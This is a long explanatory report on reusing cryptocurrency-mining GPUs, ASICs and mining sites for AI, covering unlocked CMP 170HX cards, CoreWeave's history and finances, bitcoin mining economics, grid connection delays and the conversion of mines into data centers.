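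The most detailed tests of language models on these cards are in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum. One participant shared results from July 2026 for a rented machine with eight unlocked cards. The table compares these results with Xing's.

| One CMP 170HX (8 GB version) | As sold | Xing's compiler change | Unlocked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
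| Usable memory | 8 GB | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.39 TFLOPS | 6.2 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS |
| Memory speed | 1,493 GB/s | 1,493 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| Link to the host computer | About 1 GB/s | About 1 GB/s | About 1 GB/s |
| Largest language model in the tests | 1.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 72 billion weights |

The tensor cores now worked too, at 163 TFLOPS for 16-bit matrix multiplication, or about half the A100's rated speed. A single card ran Qwen2.5-72B, compressed to four bits per weight, at 27 tokens a second. The compressed model takes up about 40 GB, and the card must read all of its weights from memory for each token, which limits it to at most 40 tokens a second. The card reached a respectable two-thirds of that limit.

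Larger models need several cards, and how well they run depends on how the operator splits them across the cards. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a group of consecutive layers (the model's stages of calculation) and passes its results to the next card. In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every layer, and the cards have to combine their results twice per layer.

Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Two cards in a pipeline send those 16 kilobytes across the link once per token. With tensor parallelism they send them 160 times, or 2.6 megabytes per token, which limits a 1 GB/s link to about 380 tokens a second. In the forum tests, two cards read prompts at 316 to 420 tokens a second with tensor parallelism, close to that limit, and at 829 to 1,167 with a pipeline. Generating text was a little faster with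 tensor parallelism (34 tokens a second against 29), because both cards read their share of the weights at the same time.

The eight cards, working as a pipeline, ran GLM-5.2, an open model that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token. They generated 30 tokens a second and read long prompts at up to 2,675 tokens a second. In a pipeline the cards take turns on each token, so a single user gets the memory of eight cards but roughly the speed of one. In another test from the same discussion, four cards with links about twice as fast ran DeepSeek V4 Flash at 98 tokens a second. Even very large models can therefore run over slow links if the operator splits them in the right way.

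Some participants were unconvinced. One thought the link made the card of little use for language models and posted a table estimating that it would run a 70-billion-weight model at only 2.5 to 4 tokens a second. The measured speed was about seven times the highest estimate. The same participant also complained that Nvidia doesn't support the cards and that nobody had shown they could run reliably around the clock, and these objections are harder to dismiss.

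In November 2026 the hardware researcher Kate Land went further with a permanent modification to the card. Nine of the ten 8 GB cards Land examined had 80 GB of working memory, and the other had 64 GB. The modification also turned on more of the chip's processing units. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, reports 120 to 126 of them, compared with 108 in an A100. Popular AI reports that the modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS in a 16-bit arithmetic benchmark, compared with 72.5 for an A100.

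Several headlines called Nvidia's CMP 170HX faster than an A100. Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that this claim rests on a single benchmark. The benchmark doesn't measure the tensor cores or the speed of a language model, and the modified card still has the slow link unless the owner does further work on the board. A mistake during the modification can destroy the card, and one hobbyist needed almost 15 hours to complete it.

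Buyers still valued the unlocked cards much more highly. Participants in the forum discussion remembered prices of $150 to $200 before the unlock, and Digital Citizen reported that prices passed $1,000 soon afterwards. For most of the four years after the Merge, anyone valuing a used CMP 170HX for AI had priced it as an 8 GB card.

None of this applies to ordinary mining cards. As Popular AI notes, a typical 8 GB GeForce card has no spare memory to unlock.

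### Bitcoin ASICs

A bitcoin ASIC consists of many copies of a circuit for SHA-256, which puts eight 32-bit numbers through 64 rounds of rotations, logical operations and additions. The output wires of one step lead directly to the inputs of the next. The designer rotates a number just by connecting its wires in a different order.

Multiplying two matrices means multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the products. SHA-256 involves no multiplication, so an ASIC built for it has no multiplication circuits. A general-purpose processor without a multiplier could still multiply by shifting and adding, but the ASIC's adders take their inputs from the previous step of the hash, and no instruction can send them anything else.

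A Bitcoin mining chip has no way to load a model or output its answers. It takes in a block header and a range of nonces to try, and it returns the nonces that meet the target. It has no large memory for weights. New software can't change these limits because they are in the wiring. Bitcoin's hashrate therefore can't be converted into an equivalent number of TFLOPS.

Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman (2025), in *Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing*, accept that ASICs can't do general computing but propose using their physical behavior for reservoir computing. This method feeds a signal into a fixed system that responds in a complicated way, and trains only a simple formula that reads the response. The system can be a physical object. Researchers have used a bucket of water, in which different inputs make different wave patterns.

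The proposal is to run old mining chips at such a low voltage that their timing becomes irregular, and to use that timing as the reservoir's response to its inputs. A useful reservoir must react differently to different inputs, and remember recent inputs briefly, then forget them. The researchers have not shown that the chips do either, and have not tested them on any standard task.

The researchers measured the time between successive results from a chip called the BM1366 as they lowered its voltage from 990 to 850 millivolts. They divided the standard deviation of these intervals by the mean, a ratio that is about 1 for a long series of random events. At lower voltages, they saw values both above and below 1. But their software calculated the ratio from only about ten events at a time, and with so few, random timing alone often gives values as far off as 0.7 or 1.3. The researchers also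 say that network or operating system delays might explain the variation.

They also suggest that the method could use 10,000 times less energy than conventional computing, though they stress that this is a theoretical projection. The calculation is wrong. It divides 2ⁿ by the logarithm of n, with n set at 10,000, which gives a number with about 3,000 digits. Even if the chips worked as reservoirs, they would suit small tasks such as processing a signal from a sensor, but they couldn't store or run a language model. Bitcoin miners who want to sell AI computing therefore have to install other chips or rent the space to someone who will.

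## How did CoreWeave get from Ethereum mining to AI?

CoreWeave built a far larger AI business than HIVE or Hut 8. It runs a GPU cloud, meaning it owns GPUs and rents out computing on them. It took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while HIVE's computing business earned $19.5 million in a whole year. CoreWeave built its AI business on chips it bought new, mostly after Ethereum mining had ended. The tens of thousands of mining cards it had owned were not the basis of that business, though people often tell the story that way.

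### From one GPU to a cloud business

CoreWeave began in 2016, when its founders mined Ethereum with a single GPU on a pool table in a Manhattan office, according to the company's own history from late 2021. They set up a mining firm called Atlantic Crypto in 2017, according to Fortune (2025), and moved into a garage in New Jersey that became their first data center.

Coin prices collapsed in 2018, and many miners had to sell their equipment. CoreWeave bought such equipment during 2018 and 2019, growing from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands across seven facilities. CoreWeave says it was also hearing from businesses that needed GPUs and found the large cloud providers expensive and limited in choice.

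The company took its present name in 2019. That year it bought Leonardo Render, a service that rendered images for the public, and it soon launched another, Concierge Render. Rendering works well even over a mining rig's slow links, so CoreWeave may well have run these services on its mining cards.

CoreWeave's early AI customers included Anlatan, the maker of NovelAI, a subscription service that uses a language model to help users write stories. CoreWeave (2022) still listed blockchain among the uses of its cloud, along with rendering and machine learning.

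CoreWeave kept mining until the Merge in mid-September 2022, using GPUs that no customer was renting at the time. Mining still brought in $9.7 million that year, or 61% of revenue, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). That is about $1.1 million for each month of mining, against an average of $0.5 million a month from everything else. Paying customers may have had priority while most of the GPUs were unrented most of the time.

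### The cluster that trained GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights, in February 2022, seven months before the Merge. EleutherAI (2022) believed it was the largest general-purpose model then open to the public, and thanked CoreWeave for providing the GPUs.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists 96 A100s, which are not mining cards, in twelve servers with eight chips each. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, connected the servers and let the GPUs exchange data without going through the servers' main processors.

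The researchers fitted one complete copy of the model into each server. The server's eight chips formed a four-stage pipeline, with two chips sharing each stage. This kept the heaviest traffic inside the server. The twelve servers worked on different pieces of text and combined their gradients over the network after every step.

The published settings show how much the network mattered. Each step covered 3.15 million tokens, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a step required 3.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 96 chips ran at 117 TFLOPS each and needed about 34 seconds per step. At that rate, the full run of 150,000 steps would take about 58 days.

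At every step, each server also had to send its 40 GB of gradients over the network about twice, for a total of about 80 GB. Its four network adapters, each rated at up to 25 GB/s, could send that much in about a second. The single gigabit port of an ordinary mining rig would take almost 11 minutes. With that port, the same 96 chips would have needed more than three years for the run and would have been idle for most of that time.

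EleutherAI's announcement is also good evidence that CoreWeave bought this hardware specifically for the cluster. It describes a year of work that included months of shipping delays caused by the chip shortage, which dates the cluster's construction to 2021. GPUs already in CoreWeave's mines would not have been subject to those delays.

CoreWeave and Anlatan began selling access to the finished model on the day of its release, through a joint venture called GooseAI.

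### What CoreWeave kept and what it bought

CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published for its March 2025 stock market listing, gives the size of its fleet at the end of each of three years. The last column is power divided by the number of GPUs.

| End of year | GPUs | Data centers | Active power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 17,000 | 3 | About 10 MW | About 590 watts |
| 2023 | More than 53,000 | 10 | More than 70 MW | About 1,320 watts |
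| 2024 | More than 250,000 | 32 | More than 360 MW | About 1,440 watts |

Even if all 17,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs from 2022 had been old mining cards and the company had never retired one, they would have made up at most a third of the fleet a year later and 7% the year after that. The real share must have been smaller, since the 17,000 included A100s.

CoreWeave's power use also indicates that its fleet consisted largely of H100s or similar chips by the end of 2023. Its average power per chip was then close to the 1,250 watts in Pilz and Heim's example of an H100 data center, a figure that includes each chip's share of the data center's other power use. Mining cards draw much less, with a median of 109 watts in McDonald's benchmarks.

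CoreWeave doesn't seem to have kept many of its mining sites. It had seven facilities by about 2019 but counted only three data centers at the end of 2022. The two counts may not use the same definition, but the three data centers together had about 10 megawatts of power, less than 3% of what the company was using two years later. Today it rents most of its space from other data center owners.

CoreWeave's relationship with Nvidia was more useful. CoreWeave had been buying Nvidia's GPUs for years, and in 2021 Nvidia made it the first cloud company in the top tier of its partner program for computing. When AI developers were competing for H100s two years later, CoreWeave had an advantage over newcomers because Nvidia already knew it as a large and reliable buyer.

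CoreWeave's staff also knew how to install and run large numbers of GPUs, though mining hadn't prepared them for much of what training clusters need, such as fast networks and liquid cooling. They seem to have learned quickly. In June 2023, a CoreWeave cluster of H100s finished a standard test of training speed in 11 minutes, which the company says was 29 times faster than its nearest competitor. The test measures total time, so the result also depends on how many chips each competitor used.

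The early customers gave CoreWeave a reputation in AI but little of its later revenue. Revenue grew by $213 million in 2023, and about 88% of the increase came from new customers. That is roughly $188 million, or more than four-fifths of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

CoreWeave was also used to borrowing before it had a large business. Its interest costs in 2022 were $9.4 million, about 60% of its revenue.

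### Loans secured on GPUs

The number of GPUs grew almost fifteenfold in two years, and CoreWeave could not have paid for them out of its earnings. Most of the money came from loans secured on the GPUs and on the contracts of the customers who would use them. According to CoreWeave, the arrangement works like this:

1. A customer signs a contract for several years on a take-or-pay basis, so it must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it.
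2. CoreWeave orders the equipment, generally when the customer signs. It usually takes about three months to go from buying a system to installing it.
3. A lender that has already committed a total sum pays it out in parts as CoreWeave builds. The lender gets a claim on the equipment and on the customer's payments.
4. The customer's payments gradually repay the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left over.

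CoreWeave arranged the first of these loans in July 2023, for $2.3 billion, ten times its revenue for the year. It arranged a second, for $7.6 billion, in May 2024. By the end of 2024, lenders had committed a total of $12.9 billion, including other borrowing.

Miners find it harder to borrow this way because they have no customers whose fixed payments they can pledge. The lenders were relying largely on CoreWeave's customers, most of whom had strong credit ratings. GPUs alone would have been poor security for a loan of several years because their resale value can fall quickly, as it did for used mining cards in 2022.

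Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2023 and 2024. CoreWeave told investors that Microsoft would account for less than half of its future contracted revenue, but that calculation included a new OpenAI contract worth up to $11.55 billion, in addition to the $15.1 billion in contracted revenue CoreWeave had at the end of 2024. This suggests that Microsoft accounted for more than half of the $15.1 billion.

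Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, has invested in the company and also rents computing from it. A shortage of Nvidia's chips or a change in how Nvidia allocates them would hurt CoreWeave more than a cloud company that designs some of its own chips.

### From the listing to late 2026

CoreWeave listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025 at $40 a share. The sale raised $1.5 billion, well short of the $4 billion target The Block had reported a few weeks earlier. The three founders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, kept about 80% of the votes. Weiss (2025) reported in *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map* that the share price had quadrupled by July. CoreWeave had bid for Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that was already its landlord.

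New contracts made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft. Parameter reported a six-year agreement with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion and a $6.5 billion expansion of the OpenAI contract, both in 2025. It also reported that CoreWeave's main constraint was a shortage of finished buildings with power for its equipment.

CoreWeave's latest figures, for the three months to September 2026, show revenue 168% higher than a year earlier and debt of about $46.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

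| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.8 million | $229 million | $1,915 million | $3,661 million |
| Operating profit or loss | −$23 million | −$14 million | $324 million | $207 million |
| Interest | $9 million | $28 million | $361 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million | $709 million |

Most of CoreWeave's net loss in 2023 and 2024 was an accounting charge. Investors held rights linked to its shares, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record those rights as a larger liability. The net loss in 2026 comes from interest, which was four times the operating profit.

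CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September 2026, up from $104 billion in June. It expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, so the contracts equal about ten years of sales at the current rate. It has to keep building to fulfill them, and plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue.

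CoreWeave still depends on a few customers, though less than before. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, takes the revenue figures from the quarterly report that CoreWeave filed on 12 November 2026. The largest customer provided 30% of revenue and the second largest 24%. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 67%. CoreWeave identifies customers only by letter in the report and may reassign the letters from one period to the next, so Sean warns against assuming that "Customer A", at 67% in one year and 24% in the next, is one company that cut back.

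The largest customer's bill rose from about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026, though it may not have been the same company in both years.

### Is it more than a debt-funded rental business?

CoreWeave's critics argue that it borrows money to buy chips anyone can buy, rents them to companies that could buy their own, and pays much of the proceeds to its lenders. One analyst Dina quotes calls it "a structurally challenged business". Many investors evidently had similar worries in October 2026, when the shares fell more than 40% amid fears of an AI bubble, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026).

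CoreWeave's preferred profit figure is adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, the cost of equipment losing its value. The critics don't accept it because interest and depreciation are two of the main costs for a company that rents out equipment bought with loans. In 2024, adjusted EBITDA was $1,219 million, or 64% of revenue, but subtracting $863 million of depreciation and $361 million of interest leaves a loss of $5 million.

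Lenders apparently have much more confidence in CoreWeave's customers than in the company itself. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November 2026 that at current interest rates the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt through 2027. Instead it was arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, at an expected rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half of what its riskier bonds pay.

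Customers have also begun to pay for construction directly. CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more cash than it brought in during the quarter, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. The newsletter contrasts CoreWeave with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generate. Two of those four are also CoreWeave's customers and could decide to do without it.

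CoreWeave replies that it generally orders chips only when it has a contract to match. Customers who had committed in advance accounted for 98% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In August 2026, Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

The company also says some GPU clouds are better than others. Intrator compared CoreWeave to a Maserati and the big general clouds to minivans, which can do anything but are not built for speed. In the prospectus, the company estimates that AI developers typically get only 35% to 45% of the theoretical speed of their chips. The GPT-NeoX-20B run reached 117 of a possible 312 TFLOPS, or 38%. Going from 35% to 45% would give a customer 29% more computing from the same chips, so a provider's skill in running a cluster can be worth a lot of money.

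Three of CoreWeave's five largest customers at the end of 2024 had signed for more within a year of their first purchase, adding about $7.8 billion in total. Existing customers also accounted for about 90% of revenue growth over the year to September 2026. This is the best evidence for CoreWeave's side, but it comes from a time when computing was scarce, and customers will renew with a mediocre supplier if there is no other. Vellante (2026), in *CoreWeave’s next test*, describes the challenge as moving from "GPU scarcity to a durable AI cloud".

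The claim that size is making CoreWeave more profitable is weaker. In the company's second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026), Intrator said its scale had begun to produce "expanding operating leverage", meaning that revenue was growing faster than costs. Operating profit in the third quarter was better than the company had planned, but it was 6% of revenue, compared with 17% in 2024, when CoreWeave was much smaller.

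So far, the critics are right about CoreWeave's debt, but it is too early to tell whether they are right that it lacks a lasting advantage. Its contracts protect it from having idle chips until the contracts expire. After that, it will have to find customers for older chips while competitors offer newer ones, and the price it gets will show how much its software and skill are worth.

### Crusoe

Crusoe also moved from cryptocurrency to AI, but it mined bitcoin, so it had no chips it could reuse for AI. From 2018 it placed containers of mining machines next to oil wells and powered them with gas that the oil companies would otherwise have burned off for lack of a pipeline. In March 2025 it agreed to sell its mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company.

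Crusoe now builds AI data centers, including a very large one in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. It already knew how to find cheap power in unlikely places and put computers there quickly. CoreWeave, by contrast, started out knowing GPUs and their maker, Nvidia, and mostly had to rely on others for buildings and power.

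## Why did bitcoin miners and AI developers start doing business?

By 2024 bitcoin miners had plenty of electricity and shrinking profits, while AI developers had money but struggled to get electricity quickly. CoreWeave signed its first big deal with Core Scientific that June, less than two months after the bitcoin halving.

### What a megawatt of mining earns

A miner's revenue depends on hashprice, the amount earned per day for each petahash per second (PH/s), or quadrillion guesses a second. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, put it at $19.04 on 6 December 2026, 27% below a record low set only a week earlier. For a miner with efficient machines, a year of mining on one megawatt then works out like this:

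1. Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses a second on 3,645 watts, or 13.5 joules per trillion guesses. One megawatt runs 274 of them, which together make 74.1 PH/s.
2. Revenue is 74.1 × $19.04 × 365 = $515,000.
3. At $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs 8,760 × $50 = $438,000.
4. That leaves $77,000.

In general, the amount left is 365,000 × H/E − 8,760 × P, where H is the hashprice, E is the machine's joules per trillion guesses and P is the price of a megawatt-hour. The $50 price is the default in the electricity model of CCAF, the Cambridge research center that tracks Bitcoin's power use. The median all-in price in the survey by Cambridge Judge Business School was $55.50, which would leave only $29,000 for staff, repairs and the machines.

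Older machines lose money. Bitmain's S19K Pro uses 23 joules per trillion guesses, so a megawatt of them earns $302,000 but has the same $438,000 power bill.

The next table applies the formula to earlier dates. *Hashrate Index Roundup (April 29, 2024)* (Harper, 2024) reports a hashprice of $49.44 shortly after the halving, half of what it had been just before. The early November figure comes from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2%...* (2026). For 2024, the table uses Cambridge's estimate that the average machine in June used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses.

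| Date | Hashprice | Machine | Revenue per megawatt-year | Left after power at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the April 2024 halving | About $99 | 2024 average | $1,280,000 | $842,000 |
| 29 April 2024 | $49.44 | 2024 average | $640,000 | $202,000 |
| 2 November 2026 | $33.10 | S21 XP | $895,000 | $457,000 |
| 2 November 2026 | $33.10 | S19K Pro | $525,000 | $87,000 |
| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | S21 XP | $515,000 | $77,000 |
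| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | S19K Pro | $302,000 | −$136,000 |

The halving cut revenue by half but left the power bill unchanged, so the margin fell by about three-quarters. Transaction fees offset some of the loss at first. Harper counted an average of 1.13 bitcoins in fees per block in the week before 29 April 2024, but the average was 0.02 in the two weeks to 27 November 2026.

Hashprice has fallen by another 61% since that April, because the same computing power earns fewer bitcoins and each bitcoin is worth less. A petahash per second earned 0.00079 bitcoins a day then and earns 0.00044 now, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Lower fees caused this 45% drop, along with miners adding machines to compete for the same 450 new coins a day. Bitcoin's price fell by 30%, from near $62,000 (TheMinerMag, *Bitcoin Hashprice Hits All-Time Low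 Under $50/PH/s*, 2024) to $43,230 on 5 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off*, 2026).

At the current difficulty, every $10,000 change in the price of bitcoin changes the S21 XP's earnings by about $118,000 per megawatt-year. The S21 XP earns enough to pay for its electricity when bitcoin is above roughly $37,000. The S19K Pro needs a price of about $63,000, and bitcoin fell below that in November.

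When miners switch off, mining difficulty falls and the remaining miners earn more, but this adjustment is too slow and too small to make the older machines profitable at this price. Belov cites an estimate that the next adjustment will cut difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise hashprice by 7%. For the S19K Pro to break even on $50 power, about 31% of the world's hashrate would have to go offline.

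### The cost of a bitcoin

The asset manager CoinShares estimated that listed miners spent an average of $79,995 in cash to produce one bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025 (The Block, *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says*, March 2026). The estimate excludes depreciation and share-based pay. With bitcoin at $43,230, a miner with those costs loses almost $37,000 on each coin.

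The cost of mining a coin varies widely between companies. Advisor Perspectives' *CoinShares Content Hub* puts it at $71,188 for CleanSpark, which has one of the most efficient fleets among listed miners, and $58,462 for another company. Both figures are still well above the current price. The network's hashrate is about the same as at the end of 2025, so each coin still takes about as many guesses to mine. Miners can cut the cost per coin by running only their best machines, but then part of the site's power goes unused.

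### What AI offered instead

Miners signed AI deals in 2024 because AI paid better than mining. The collapse in late 2026 can't explain those deals, since mining on average machines in 2024 still left about $200,000 per megawatt-year after electricity. Core Scientific's original agreement with CoreWeave was projected to bring in $8.7 billion over 12 years for about 500 megawatts, or $1.45 million per megawatt a year. That was more than twice what mining brought in just after the halving, and the price didn't depend on bitcoin.

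The gap has since widened. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) estimated that six firms hosting AI earned between $86 and $300 per megawatt-hour, with a median of about $180. At the December hashprice, mining earns $59 per megawatt-hour with an S21 XP and $34 with an S19K Pro. These figures are revenue, and an AI building costs about ten times as much per megawatt as a mine, so the gap in profit is smaller than the gap in revenue.

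Fidelity tried to allow for this by estimating how high hashprice would have to go before mining paid as well as hosting AI chips. In January 2026 it put the figure at $60 to $70 for machines that use 20 joules per trillion guesses, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining*. At the current difficulty, that requires a bitcoin price of roughly $138,000 to $161,000, above the record of around $125,000 set in October 2025. Even if the price rose that far, more miners would switch on their machines and push hashprice back down.

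### The wait for electricity

A developer who wants 100 megawatts or more at a new site usually has to go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the local utility for a stated amount of power at a stated place.
2. The utility and the grid operator simulate whether the lines and power plants can supply it, including when a line or plant fails.
3. The developer pays a deposit and signs an agreement, which often includes paying for upgrades to the grid.
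4. The utility or the developer orders the equipment and builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can use.
5. The utility switches on the connection, often in stages.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that a data center there needing over 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. A common reason for such waits is the need for new transmission lines, which take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

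Even where power lines have spare capacity, a project can be delayed by the wait for substation transformers. Large transformers are built to order, and few factories make the biggest ones. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that delivery took 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. AI chips become outdated in about the same time. CoreWeave needs about three months to buy and install a computing system.

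Texas long offered faster grid connections, and many bitcoin miners settled there. Its grid operator, ERCOT, now has far more requests than it can study one by one. In *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, Walton (2026) reported in June that data centers made up almost 90% of the 438-gigawatt queue and that the state would begin studying projects in batches. By early August the estimate was 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand in 2023 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The increase of 36 gigawatts in about six weeks was larger than the 22 gigawatts that all the world's bitcoin miners used in late 2025.

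On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until the state had audited the queue, and ERCOT delayed its first batch. Developers must disclose who owns and finances a project, how much water it will use and how it will affect the community. Those who don't may be refused a connection (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

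### Are mining sites really faster?

A working bitcoin mine has already completed all five steps. It has a live substation, an electricity contract, land with room for heavy equipment, and permits. An AI developer who leases it can skip years of waiting and has only the construction left to wait for. This is the best argument for mining sites, and I think it holds for a large mine in a good location.

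An AI company's choice between buying and leasing a mining site depends partly on whether the right to draw power transfers in a sale. That right comes from an agreement between a utility and a specific customer at a specific site, so a buyer would normally need the utility's consent to take it over. A lease can avoid this problem because the mining firm remains the utility's customer and the AI company is its tenant.

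A mine's existing power arrangements may not suit an AI tenant. Unlike miners, AI tenants generally want electricity around the clock. If the utility approved a 100-megawatt mine on the understanding that it would switch off when demand was high, the site may not have 100 megawatts of uninterrupted power for AI. The tenant might need batteries or generators, or the utility might have to study the site again. The price of electricity can also change. For example, Chelan County's public utility in Washington State has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners, so a miner there who switched to AI would need new terms.

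Location rules out other sites. Miners built wherever power was cheap, and some of those places lack a fast fiber connection and a second one as backup. Distance is less of a problem, because a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, a delay users are unlikely to notice when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer. But a remote site still needs fiber laid to it, electricians and pipefitters to build it, and technicians willing to work there permanently. The Block reports that CoinShares considers the cheap, intermittent power some miners use better suited to bitcoin than to AI.

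Many mines are also too small. Ten mines of 12 megawatts are no substitute for the single large site that a training cluster needs.

The gigawatts a mining firm describes as its "capacity" or "pipeline" may include power it doesn't have. The figure can combine a running mine, a signed agreement for an unbuilt substation, and a request the utility hasn't studied. Only the running mine gives an AI developer a head start. A mining firm's request waits in the same queue as everyone else's, and in Texas it faces the same audit. The bitcoin miner MARA was among the companies that committed to Abbott's standards for data centers, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026).

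Requests are also poor evidence of what will be built, because developers can ask for power in several places and build in one. The utility AEP Ohio had about 30 gigawatts of data center requests. That fell to 13 gigawatts after regulators approved rules in 2025 that made data centers pay for most of the power they reserved, even if they didn't use it. In Texas, CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected 14 gigawatts of projects to be eligible for ERCOT's first batch (Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*), but eligible projects still have to pass the study.

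Anyone comparing mining firms needs to know how many megawatts each site can draw today, at what hours, and under whose name, because a company-wide total leaves out these details.

### Local votes

Permits became harder to get in 2026. On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

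These votes probably make existing mines more valuable, because a competitor may no longer be able to build nearby. US zoning rules usually let a lawful business carry on after the rules change, but that protection often doesn't cover a new use or a larger building. Turning a mine into an AI data center can involve both, so a mining firm may have to ask for permission again from neighbors who have put up with years of fan noise.

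The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital, which started out hosting bitcoin miners, began building a large AI data center in 2025. The data center is on a new site rather than at an old bitcoin mine.

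## What does it take to turn a bitcoin mine into an AI data center?

A company that converts a bitcoin mine for AI usually keeps the land, the substation and the right to draw power, but replaces almost everything between the substation and the chips. Core Scientific, the bitcoin miner that became CoreWeave's landlord, has been converting mines since 2024, and its filings give dates and costs for much of the work.

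### What stays and what goes

| System | A typical mine | What an AI tenant needs | The old part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | Live and sized for the mine | The same power at all hours | Kept, sometimes enlarged |
| Wiring to the racks | One supply | Two separate supplies | Rebuilt |
| Cooling | Fans and outside air | Liquid piped to the chips | Scrapped |
| Backup power | Little or none | Batteries and generators | Nothing to reuse |
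| Uptime | Can stop at any time | A guarantee in the contract | Needs spare equipment and more staff |
| Fiber | One modest line | Fast lines on separate routes | Extended |
| Building and floor | Light shell on a concrete slab | Sealed halls, racks weighing over a tonne | Slab sometimes kept, shell often demolished |
| Security | Fence and cameras | Guards and controlled entry | Mostly rebuilt |

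Bitcoin miners already handle power loads similar to those of AI racks. Core Scientific says in its annual report for 2025 that a conventional data center rack draws about 5 to 15 kilowatts and an AI rack 50 or more, increasingly above 100. A set of shelves holding 27 Antminer S21 XPs draws 98 kilowatts. The company argues that this experience helps it build for AI. It does help with transformers and heavy cabling, but much less with cooling.

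A mine blows outside air through its machines. To remove 100 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius takes 5.5 cubic meters of air a second. Through the front of a single rack, that is a constant wind of about 17 kilometers an hour. Water that warms by the same amount does the job at 1.6 liters a second. A typical liquid system works like this:

1. Pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips.
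2. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger and passes its heat to a second loop of water.
3. The second loop carries the heat outside, where fans or chillers remove it.
4. Air conditioning deals with the heat from parts that have no plates.

Some newer mines also use liquid cooling and may be able to keep some of their outdoor cooling equipment, but ordinary air-cooled mines have none that can be reused.

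Backup power is another large addition. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that the computers at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, have 262 megawatts of power. Keeping that load running through a five-minute outage would take about 22 megawatt-hours of batteries, and a longer outage would take almost 90 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, not counting the cooling. A tenant that only trains models might accept less backup, since it can restart from a checkpoint, but one that serves users around the clock probably won't.

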